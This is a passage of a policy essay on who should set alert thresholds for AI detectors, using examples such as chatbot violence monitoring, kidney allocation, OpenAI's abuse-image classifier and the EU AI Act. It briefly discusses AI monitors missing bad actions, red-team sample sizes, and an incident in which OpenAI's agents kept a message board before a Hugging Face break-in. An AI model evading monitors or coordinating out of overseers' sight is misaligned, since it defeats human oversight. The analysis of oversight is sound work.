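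The other two evaluators' work is less relevant to this question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

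The announced terms don't give any evaluator the power to set or veto a threshold. The first phase also concentrates on models in training and internal use, so it leaves out the thresholds that affect the public most directly, such as those applied to customers' conversations and to police referrals. Anthropic's arrangement could cover more, since its evaluators are supposed to see how models are built and deployed, but the company has not settled the standards for their access and reporting.

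Even a finding about a threshold might not become public. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide what they conclude and publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. An evaluator could still publish how many bad actions a monitor missed without revealing the monitor's threshold.

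### Who chooses the overseer

An overseer can lose its independence to the companies it watches, a problem known as *capture*. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI approves the members of several assessment teams and can choose which employees the teams speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees matter because they tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. An evaluator who could talk only to approved employees might never have met the ones who knew about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

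OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a different concern. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

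Companies could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. A legal right of access would help more. An examiner can inspect a New York bank's records even if the bank disliked the last report, whereas NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between AI companies and their evaluators. Industry can influence regulators too. New York dropped its staffing ban after a consultation in which the industry took part, though the one-sided ban was a poor rule and dropping it isn't evidence of capture.

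### Distance and delay

An overseer also knows less than the people who run the system. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Six days may be enough to find serious failures, but probably not to estimate how often a rare one occurs. A regulator would have struggled to foresee how much the performance of Epic's sepsis model would vary between hospitals.

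The overseer's more limited knowledge matters most if it sets the threshold itself. An overseer that demands evidence can make the company do the counting and then check a sample. Part 504 roughly does this, and it suits AI better than the drug-test approach as long as scores lack a common unit.

AI models also change faster than institutions do. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. The drug-test cut-off took 22 months to get from proposal to final notice, though it was a single number for a substance that doesn't change. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models before their release in November 2026 because the models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. If OpenAI had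 needed a regulator's approval, it might have had to delay the release or keep the weaker setting.

An auditor's finding about last month's threshold is of limited use if the company has since changed the detector. Evaluators have already run into this problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

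Yearly certification would be too slow for a company that releases several models a year. An overseer could instead require new error rates with every new model, and let a company make an urgent change first and justify it afterwards. Banks can already do something similar under SR 26-2. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The overseer could also let a company change an alert threshold within an agreed range, and require approval only for changes outside that range.

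### Who answers for the number

Adding an overseer gives everyone involved someone else to blame. A developer can point to the regulator's approval, the regulator to the auditor's report, and the auditor to its limited access. Part 504 tries to prevent this by requiring a signature, but the signature's value depends on what the signer knows. Standard Chartered (2017) made its financial crime compliance department the signatory, with the board's endorsement, and described certification as a "Bank-wide effort" that also drew on data management, IT, model governance, internal audit and several other teams. The signer certifies compliance "to the best of" their knowledge, and may know very little about why one threshold among hundreds has its current value.

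A record for each threshold would make it harder to shift blame. It would name the person who chose the value, the evidence they had and anyone who could have vetoed it but didn't. A risk office that can block a threshold should share responsibility for the ones it doesn't block, while an outside evaluator that can only write a report should be responsible only for that report. With such a record of OpenAI's standard for stopping a test, investigators could tell whether the staff who let the June run continue had misjudged the alert or had correctly followed a standard that someone else had set too high.

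## The case for dividing the decision

Each of the three bodies lacks information that the expected-cost rule needs. The developer doesn't know how busy a customer's staff are, the deployer often can't tell how reliable a score is, and an overseer knows about both only second-hand. A natural compromise is to let each supply the part it knows best. That works only if someone can say how likely a case is to be a true one without first deciding how bad it would be to miss it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether factual judgments can be separated from value judgments in this way, and their arguments apply to classifiers with little change.

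### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that scientists make moral judgments as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Raising an alert is like accepting a hypothesis, so on his view nobody can decide when to raise one without at least a rough idea of how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed alert.

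Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and the people who have to act on it can decide for themselves how bad each kind of error would be. He added that one hypothesis may matter to many decisions in which mistakes have different consequences, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. Epic made a similar point about the different users of its sepsis score.

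Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. This argument is harder to dismiss when it concerns a software company, where someone has to approve the scores before customers rely on them, than when it concerns a scientist's private beliefs.

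Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values also enter much earlier. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who calls them cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while one who calls them non-cancerous risks the public's health. Any probability calculated from those counts reflects the pathologist's choice, and a reader who sees only the probability can't correct for it.

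### Labels, loss functions and calibration

Douglas's argument applies well to training labels. A detector learns from past cases that people have marked as true or not, and someone has to decide what to do with the borderline ones. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about which patients had sepsis. A chatbot company has to decide whether an angry threat that probably won't be carried out counts as planning violence.

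The decision about what counts as a true case changes R, the number of times worse it is to miss a true case than to raise a false alert. Suppose that in every million conversations, 10 users are seriously planning violence and another 40 make angry threats. Suppose also that missing a serious plan is 200 times as bad as a false alert, and missing a threat is 5 times as bad. If only serious plans count as true cases, R is 200. If threats count too, the average missed case is less serious and R falls to 44. An overseer who fixed R at 200 and didn't notice that the developer had widened the label would make the company flag every conversation with at least a 0.5% chance of being a true case, when the right threshold is about 2.2%.

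Values enter less obviously through the *loss function*, the formula that penalises wrong predictions during training. Flores and colleagues connect the common formulas to cost ratios. Accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100%. Log loss gives extra weight to thresholds near either end, so it may suit rare and serious cases better. A detector does best on both the Brier score and log loss by giving the true probabilities. The choice between them matters only because real detectors don't achieve this, and the formula influences where they fall short.

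Few developers seem to give customers what Jeffrey's division of labour requires. Flores and colleagues used an AI model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

Jeffrey's argument is strongest on calibration. Anyone can check whether 20% of the cases scored 0.2 turned out to be true without having a view on how bad a miss is. But how closely the scores need to match the observed rates depends on where people will set the threshold. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters at a threshold of 33%. With R at 300, the chatbot company's threshold is about 0.33%, so the same error is larger than the threshold. A developer therefore can't call its scores well calibrated without some idea of the cost ratios its customers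 will use, which is roughly what Rudner argued.

Jeffrey's separation mostly holds at the final step. A developer can produce scores without choosing R, and two customers can apply different values of R to the same scores. The separation breaks down earlier, when the developer chooses labels and decides how accurate the scores must be. But the developer can write those choices down so that others can object to them. The decision can be divided if the developer supplies the scores along with its definition of a true case and the range in which it has checked the scores.

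### Who supplies what

Under a divided scheme, the developer supplies calibrated scores and a table of error rates at many thresholds. The deployer supplies its base rate and the number of alerts its staff can handle, and proposes a threshold. The oversight function sets limits on R, checks that they suit the definition of a true case, and decides whether to approve changes that would break them.

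Limiting R also avoids the problem that AI scores have no common unit. Suppose two companies buy the same detector, with the settings A and B described earlier, and an overseer requires R to be between 50 and 250. At the first company, 10 conversations in a million are true cases, and setting B is better for every R in that range. At the second, 100 in a million are true cases, and the more sensitive setting A is better throughout the range. The companies take a missed case equally seriously, but they end up with different thresholds because true cases are ten times as common at the second. If the overseer had fixed one threshold for both, it would have been wrong for at least one of them.

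The limits also expose staff shortages. Suppose the second company has enough reviewers for only 200 alerts per million conversations. Setting A would raise about 1,090 and B about 160, so the company could staff only B. At this company's base rate, B makes sense only if R is below 30, but the overseer's minimum is 50, so the company would have to hire reviewers or ask for an exemption. Either way, the overseer would learn about the shortage before a missed case revealed it.

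If one company both develops and deploys the system, dividing the decision between two of its departments may improve the estimates but does nothing for outsiders. The scheme therefore depends almost entirely on the overseer.

### Kidney allocation over a range of cost ratios

Almost 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the US in 2023 went unused. National rules rank the patients for each kidney, and an organ procurement organisation offers it to them in order while the kidney deteriorates. If the organisation expects this to take too long, it can place the kidney out of sequence, but that passes over patients with a better claim.

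*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to flag kidneys for out-of-sequence placement. A true case is a kidney that no patient accepts within the first 100 offers. Missing one risks wasting the kidney, and a false alert means patients are passed over for no good reason.

They leave the choice of R to others and define seven values, from 10 down to about 0.11. (They state the inverse ratio, the cost of a false alert divided by the cost of a miss.) At 10, the tool flags any kidney with more than a 9% chance of being hard to place. At 0.11, it flags only those with more than a 90% chance. A graph shows how many kidneys of reasonable quality each model would rightly and wrongly flag as R changes, so people who disagree about R can compare the effects of their choices.

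But nearly all the detailed results use an R of 2. At that value, the most accurate model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys of reasonable quality in the test data, and 1,870 of the 13,612 other kidneys. Someone who thought a wasted kidney was four times as bad as an unfair placement would have to read the error rates off the graph.

Whether R is 2 or 4 would matter in practice. One of the tool's rules covers kidneys of middling quality with low creatinine, a sign that the donor's kidneys were working well. Their chance of being hard to place is between about 24% and 32%. The tool would keep them in sequence with R at 2, where the threshold is 33%, but flag them with R at 4, where it is 20%. The test data contain 756 such kidneys.

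Two simple models each give a 99% confidence range for the probability, and the tool follows a model only if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. The tool decided 93.5% of the test cases and left the other 6.5% to humans, because both ranges included the threshold or the models gave opposite answers. Choosing 99% is another of the judgments Rudner described about how much evidence is enough. The share of cases the tool can decide also depends on R and is lowest when the two errors are about equally bad, so an overseer that changed R could also change how many kidneys humans have to review.

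The labels show Douglas's problem. Pollack and colleagues chose 100 offers as the cut-off because over 90% of the kidneys that patients eventually accepted had been placed by then, and because 58% of those still unplaced were later discarded, compared with 20% at the start. The choice is sensible, but around four in ten of the remaining kidneys were not recorded as discarded. A missed case therefore wastes a kidney only some of the time, and whoever sets R should count only that share of the loss.

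The labels also record what surgeons did, which may not be what they should have done. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the tool's rules with the medical literature. The agent suggested changing eight rules that flagged a kidney so that they kept it in sequence instead. Six of the eight involved high creatinine, which can come from a short-term injury that some recent studies suggest need not shorten the life of the transplant. If those studies are right, the tool had learned to accurately predict rejections that were mistakes. The check was exploratory, had no clinical validation, and covered only the rules in force with R at 2.

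Calibration is good, with predicted and observed rates differing by about one percentage point or less on average. But the test kidneys came from the same years as the training kidneys, and the share of hard-to-place kidneys rose from 28% in 2016–2019 to 42% in 2023–2025. A procurement organisation would need evidence that the scores stay well calibrated in a year whose data the developers didn't use.

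Pollack and colleagues leave it to future work to ask clinicians and procurement staff what R should be. Those groups know the most about wasted kidneys, but patients who are passed over because of a false alert also have a stake in R. The national body that writes the allocation rules already has to balance reducing waste against the interests of those patients, so it is a better candidate to set the limits.

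### OpenAI's abuse-image classifier

A partial version of the scheme is already in use. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse images, including ones that match no known image, and made it free to organisations it has vetted. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that the classifier gives reviewers risk scores to help them decide which images to examine first. Each organisation can therefore choose how high a score must be before a reviewer looks at the image.

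OpenAI's older moderation model lets customers choose who sets the threshold. According to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, the model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harmful content. A customer can accept OpenAI's threshold by using the flag or apply its own to the score.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the first result, since the same number of true alerts in 52% of the total makes each alert 1.9 times as likely to be true. These figures don't give the precision (the share of flagged images that are abusive), which could have risen from 2%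 to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

Early results from OpenAI's partners don't settle the matter. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure leaves out lower scores, and the second depends on the company's ban policy as well as the classifier. The two companies probably also had different base rates, so a third company can't infer its own precision from either figure.

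For that, it needs error rates from the developer. OpenAI published a *model card*, a document describing the classifier's performance and limitations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card gives results by age, race and sex, and shows weaker performance on images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups. It also explains why precision on live traffic can be very different from precision on a test set. ROOST makes free safety software and was a launch partner, so it had reason to describe the card favourably, but these are the right things to publish. François, Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at ROOST, write in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (2026) that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them.

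Nobody in this arrangement limits the cost ratio. OpenAI approves an organisation only if it can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hub. That condition covers only what happens after an alert, so an organisation with one part-time reviewer could meet it and still set the threshold so high that the reviewer saw almost nothing. ROOST says thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing, which it blames on a lack of tools. A free classifier should help providers that want to find these images, but a provider that prefers not to find them can still choose a very high threshold.

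### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act is the most developed legal version of a divided scheme. It gives separate duties to providers (its word for developers) and deployers, and public authorities supervise both. The duties that matter most for thresholds apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring and remote facial recognition, and the AI in many medical devices.

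| Article | What it requires | What it means for an alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider manages risks throughout the system's life and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The provider makes the first value judgment |
| 13 | The provider gives deployers instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | The instructions could include error rates at many thresholds |
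| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Staff need few enough alerts to judge each one properly |
| 15 | The provider achieves an appropriate level of accuracy and declares it | The provider can choose which measure of accuracy to declare |
| 25 | Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider | A deployer that changes the threshold may take on the provider's duties |
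| 26 | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns competent staff, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | The deployer can choose a threshold only as far as the instructions allow |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use | The provider could notice that a base rate or error rate has changed |

Article 9 also requires testing against "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance. These are pass marks for the whole system, such as a minimum sensitivity, and do not specify the alert threshold.

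The Act gets the flow of information roughly right. Providers give deployers error rates under Article 13, and deployers report back on how the system performs in use under Articles 26 and 72. Police forces are an exception because they don't have to share sensitive operational data with the provider, so a supplier of facial recognition software might never learn how its threshold performs in police use.

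The Act is weaker on values. It never mentions a cost ratio, and for most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider assesses its own compliance. It also doesn't require the figures a deployer would need to calculate precision, so a provider might satisfy Article 15 by declaring only an AUC.

The Act sometimes sets the standard for reviewing an alert instead of the threshold for raising one. For remote facial recognition, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

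Much of what the earlier sections describe lies outside these rules. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but explicitly excludes fraud detection, and it doesn't mention a chatbot company's monitoring of its own users.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until then, nobody will know how authorities treat a badly chosen threshold.

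### Can changing a threshold make a deployer a provider?

A deployer that becomes a provider under Article 25 must meet the provider's obligations, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system complies. The original provider stops being the provider of that system, although it must generally still cooperate. Few hospitals could meet these obligations, so even a small risk of becoming a provider would be a strong reason to keep the default threshold.

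Whether a hospital that changes a threshold remains a deployer depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Suppose a sepsis product's instructions allow thresholds from 15 to 35, and the provider has tested that whole range. A hospital that moves from 25 to 20 is making a change the provider planned for, so it remains a deployer.

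If the hospital chose 5, it would probably breach Article 26 by departing from the instructions. It is less clear whether the hospital would also become a provider. It could argue that the software and its scores are unchanged. An authority could answer that the declared error rates no longer describe the alerts, and that staff can't properly oversee a system that flags half the ward. The authority's argument seems stronger for a large change, but the Act's text doesn't settle the question.

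A change of purpose is easier to judge. If a bank started using a fraud detector's scores to turn down loan applicants, it would be putting a system that is not on the high-risk list to a use that is. Article 25 would then make the bank a provider, even if it never changed the threshold.

These rules give developers considerable power over their customers' thresholds. A developer can keep control by approving only one value, or leave its customers with the blame by approving every value. Developers would do better to approve the range in which they have measured error rates and to publish those rates. A hospital would then know which thresholds it may choose and what error rates would probably result. Regulators could encourage this by asking developers to justify any unusually narrow or wide range.

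### What to record

The division works only if each body can see what the others contributed. The responsibility record proposed in the last section can also show this, with a few more entries. The table shows the completed record for the invented chatbot company and for the kidney tool.

| Entry | Chatbot company | Kidney tool |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a true case | A user seriously planning violence, in the judgment of two reviewers | A kidney that no patient accepts in the first 100 offers |
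| Owner | The head of safety, by name | None yet |
| Value | Setting B on version 4 of the detector | A 33% chance of being hard to place |
| Base rate and its source | 10 per million, from reviewed alerts and a sample of unflagged conversations | 35%, from national records for 2016–2019 and 2023–2025 |
| Cost ratio and who chose it | 200, chosen by the company within the overseer's limits of 50 to 250 | 2, chosen by the researchers |
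| Expected alerts | 106 per million conversations, 6 of them true | About 38 per 100 kidneys, 27 of them true |
| Groups affected | False-positive rates by language, and for people writing fiction | Patients passed over, with no error rates by patient group |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new detector, a new definition, or a base rate above 15 per million | None stated |

The gaps in the last column are acceptable in a research project, but a procurement organisation would have to fill them before using the tool.

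The company can calculate some of the conditions that should make it reconsider its decision. With R at 200, setting A becomes better than B once the base rate passes 15 per million, so an estimate above that should trigger a review. Counting alerts would be a poor way to detect such a rise, because nearly all alerts are false. If the base rate rose from 10 to 15 per million, total alerts would rise only from 106 to 109 per million. The number that reviewers confirm would rise from 6 to 9, which is proportionally larger but could easily be chance in a single batch. A jump in total alerts is more likely to mean that the false-positive rate has risen, perhaps because of a new kind of harmless traffic.

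The overseer should see a change of definition even if the threshold stays the same, because it changes what R means.

### Does shared ownership leave nobody responsible?

If three bodies each own part of a decision, each can blame the other two. The record helps because someone can check most of the parts separately. Suppose the chatbot company misses a user who goes on to attack someone. The conversation had scored 0.3%, below the threshold of about 0.5% that follows from setting R at 200. An investigator can check whether about 3 in 1,000 conversations with that score were true cases. If the figure was 30 in 1,000, the scores were wrong, and the record should show whether the developer calibrated them badly or the company used them at a base rate they weren't made for.

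If the scores were right, the company had correctly applied a rule that accepts some misses. Out of 1,000 such conversations, 997 involve nobody planning violence. Critics could still say that R should have been higher, and they would know who had chosen it and who had approved the limits. Arguing about that choice is more useful than arguing about why an employee failed to notice a particular conversation.

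However, under a purely divided scheme, no one is responsible for catching mismatches between the parties' work. For example, a developer could calibrate a sepsis model on billing codes while a hospital estimates its base rate from doctors' diagnoses. Even if both worked carefully, the threshold would be wrong because they were counting different patients.

For that reason, the scheme still needs one owner for the final value, who confirms that the parts fit together. This should usually be someone at the deployer, because the deployer sees the alerts and can switch the system off. The owner must also be free to refuse to run the system, and should refuse if the developer won't say how it defined a true case or what the error rates are. A small clinic has little power to demand this information from a large supplier, so the overseer should require developers to publish it.

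Giving one organisation every part of the decision doesn't guarantee a responsible owner either. OpenAI controlled all the monitoring of its own agents, and the Hugging Face break-in still happened.

A stronger objection is that the scheme takes a lot of work. A large bank may have hundreds of thresholds, and an overseer that had to approve limits for all of them would soon approve them without reading them. An office spam filter needs no overseer. The full scheme is worth the work where an error can seriously harm someone who has no say in the threshold.

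## Whether base rates and error costs can be measured, and by whom

The completed record in the last section used a base rate of 10 per million and a cost ratio of 200 for an invented chatbot company. A real company would have to estimate both numbers. People who want the developer to set the threshold say it knows how often true cases occur and how the detector scores them. Those who favour the deployer say it knows what each error costs, and those who favour an oversight function say it can speak for the people affected. Some of these inputs take a few weeks to measure, while others need more cases than most organisations will ever handle.

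### Why alerts can't reveal missed cases

At setting B, the chatbot company reviews 106 alerts per million conversations and confirms 6 of them. There could be 10 true cases per million conversations, of which the detector misses 4, or 60, of which it misses 54. The company would see the same alerts either way, so confirmed alerts give only a minimum for the base rate.

Banks have the same problem. Vis (2022), in *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models*, a thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, explains that a bank can't easily check its software against the truly unusual transactions because it has no list of them. The usual way around this is *below-the-line testing*, in which analysts review a sample of the transactions that raised no alert. The chatbot company could do it in five steps:

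1. Fix the definition of a true case and choose a period, then collect every conversation from that period that raised no alert.
2. Split these conversations into bands by score, including a narrow band just below the threshold.
3. Draw conversations at random from each band, and record what share of the band they make up. The company might take all of the narrow band and 1 in 1,000 of the rest.
4. Have reviewers judge them without seeing the scores.
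5. Multiply each true case they find by the number of conversations it stands for. A true case from a band sampled at 1 in 1,000 counts as 1,000.

Adding the weighted total to the confirmed alerts gives an estimate of all true cases, and so of the base rate. Dividing the confirmed alerts by that estimate gives the sensitivity.

### How many reviews a rare event needs

If reviewers find no true cases in a sample, the rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of finding no true cases among n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a sample of n items with no true cases gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3 ÷ n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

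To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case, the company would have to review 300,000 of them and find none. At one minute each, that is 5,000 hours of reading other people's conversations. Even finding none would allow for up to 10 missed cases per million, so setting B, which catches 6 per million, might have a sensitivity of only 38%. The company would probably find some. If setting B misses 4 cases per million, there is about a 70% chance that the sample contains at least one, and finding just one would raise the upper bound to about 16 per million.

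Banks sometimes use far smaller samples. Vis compared ways of finding the right threshold, using samples of 264 synthetic transactions. If a sample of that size contains no unusual transactions, it shows that less than about 1.1% of all transactions below the threshold are unusual. That may be enough for a bank whose stated tolerance is around 1%, but the chatbot company would learn almost nothing from it.

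Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates sample sizes for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to get harmful answers out of an AI model. The same arithmetic applies here, with missed cases counted instead of harmful answers.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials that keep the chance of false reassurance below 5% | Clean trials needed at a loss ratio of 100 |
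|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The last column concerns a regulator deciding whether to let a company release a model. The model's harm rate is either the rate in the first column, which would be unacceptable, or half of it, which would be acceptable. The regulator initially considers the two equally likely. Releasing an unacceptable model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, so the regulator should wait until the odds of the higher rate fall to 1 to 100. Each clean trial lowers those odds only slightly, because either kind of model would usually pass it.

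The number of clean trials needed also depends on the starting odds. A regulator who initially thought the model 10 times as likely to be acceptable as not would need only 460,514 at the rarest rate. Both figures are well above the 100,000 independent trials that Kaur treats as a practical limit in these calculations. The calculation uses the loss ratio before anyone has chosen an alert threshold, which supports Rudner's point that deciding when there is enough evidence takes a value judgment.

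These figures are correct only if the conversations are independent, but conversations with the same user tend to resemble one another. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the company's 300,000 reviews would be equivalent to about 158,000 independent ones. The company could avoid most of this loss by sampling only one conversation per user.

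Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1 in every 100,000 harmless conversations, they will report about three missed cases in a sample of 300,000 that contains none. A second person should therefore check every case a reviewer reports, especially one that the weighting will multiply by 1,000.

A company might use language models as cheap reviewers, but these could miss the same cases as the detector. In the voting study by Li and Hai, repeated votes from one model had a median error correlation of 1.00, so asking the same model three times added almost nothing. The errors of openly available models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. If the detector and the reviewer are built on related models, the reviewer may find no missed cases in a sample only because both models miss the same ones.

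### Measuring only what the choice depends on

The company can choose between settings A and B without knowing how many true cases both of them miss. It only needs to know about the conversations that A would flag and B would not. There are 903 of these per million, and 3 of them are true cases.

If reviewers read all of the roughly 9,000 conversations in this band from a stream of 10 million, they will find around 30 true cases. That takes 150 hours instead of 5,000. Allowing for chance, 30 finds would imply between about 210 and 450 false alerts for each extra true case caught. The company can stay with setting B with some confidence if its cost ratio is 200, but it needs more data if the ratio is 300.

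Vis distinguishes two versions of below-the-line testing that match these two questions: sampling everything below the threshold, or only a band near it. Sampling the band is enough for a small change to the threshold, but it can't uncover true cases that the detector scores very low. The Gemini probe that missed most harmful requests in very long prompts had this kind of weakness, and a company could keep reviewing the probe's borderline cases without noticing the problem.

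Finding such a weakness by random sampling takes many trials. Kaur shows that a test can provide much more evidence per trial if it sharply separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose a team of skilled testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, one failed attempt by the team would be as informative as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list that produced no harmful response. An evaluator has to measure that 90% on a system known to be unsafe, and Kaur says almost no AI company reports such a figure. The chatbot company could similarly have actors write conversations that contain real warning signs and count how many the detector catches. This would measure the detector's sensitivity to those conversations, but not the base rate.

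### Test sets with too many true cases

Because true cases are rare, developers often test detectors on collections that contain many more of them than real traffic does. Developers can measure sensitivity well this way, but the precision they measure is far too high. Suppose the chatbot company tests setting A on 1,000 true cases and 1,000 harmless conversations. It gets 900 true alerts and about 1 false one, a precision of 99.9%. In real traffic, the same setting has a precision of 0.9%.

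*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* covers the same problem in medical studies that include every patient who became ill but only a sample of those who stayed well. The remedy is to weight each person by the number of people they represent. In the chatbot test, each harmless conversation represents 99,999, so the single false alert counts as 99,999 and the precision falls to the correct 0.9%.

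But the corrected figure depends on a single false alert. The test could by chance have produced none, which would have made the weighted precision 100%, or three, which would have made it 0.3%. Weighting removes the bias but adds no information about harmless traffic. The company should measure sensitivity on the enriched set and the false-positive rate on a large sample of ordinary conversations, then combine both with the base rate.

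The true cases in a test set may also differ from real ones, and weighting can't fix this. Kaur found that the prompts in two widely used sets of harmful requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' questions. That comparison doesn't show how the test prompts differ from real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Without some link between the test and real use, a clean test result doesn't put an upper limit on harm in real use.

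### Base rates that change

Even a good estimate goes out of date. The share of hard-to-place kidneys rose by half in a few years, and Vis lists changes in a bank's products, customers and markets as reasons to adjust its monitoring. People who want to avoid detection also adapt. If the chatbot company's confirmed alerts fell from 6 to 3 per million, there might be half as many users planning violence, or users might have learned to avoid the detector. A real decline would justify a higher threshold, while evasion would call for a lower one or a new detector. The company could distinguish the two by checking a sample from below the threshold, but only if the sample was large enough.

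An organisation that handles more cases can notice a change sooner. In the last section's example, a higher base rate raised the chatbot company's confirmed alerts from 6 to 9 per million. The company would need about five million conversations for an 80% chance of recognising this increase as more than luck. A developer with 100 million conversations a year would have that many in under three weeks, while a customer with 20,000 a year would need 250 years.

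This favours the developer, but the developer's total across customers could hide a sharp rise at one of them. A customer that knows about a local change, such as a school that has received a threat, may have better reason to revise its base rate than any count could provide.

### Obtaining a cost ratio

The deployer's accounts are the easiest source of a cost ratio. They record what reviewers' time costs, what the company refunds, and how many customers leave after a false alert. But they omit harms such as a user's fear of a police visit, and they include harm from a missed case only if someone sues or claims compensation. Accounts may be enough for card fraud, where most of the loss is money. For other uses, they show little beyond the cost of handling an alert.

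Researchers can measure error costs by asking the people affected. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) gave 75 London patients and 50 healthcare professionals a series of choices between two bowel scans. The standard scan found 85% of cancers. The enhanced scan found 95%, which meant one more cancer found among 5,000 people, but it also caused more false positives, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of extra false positives to find the most that each participant would accept.

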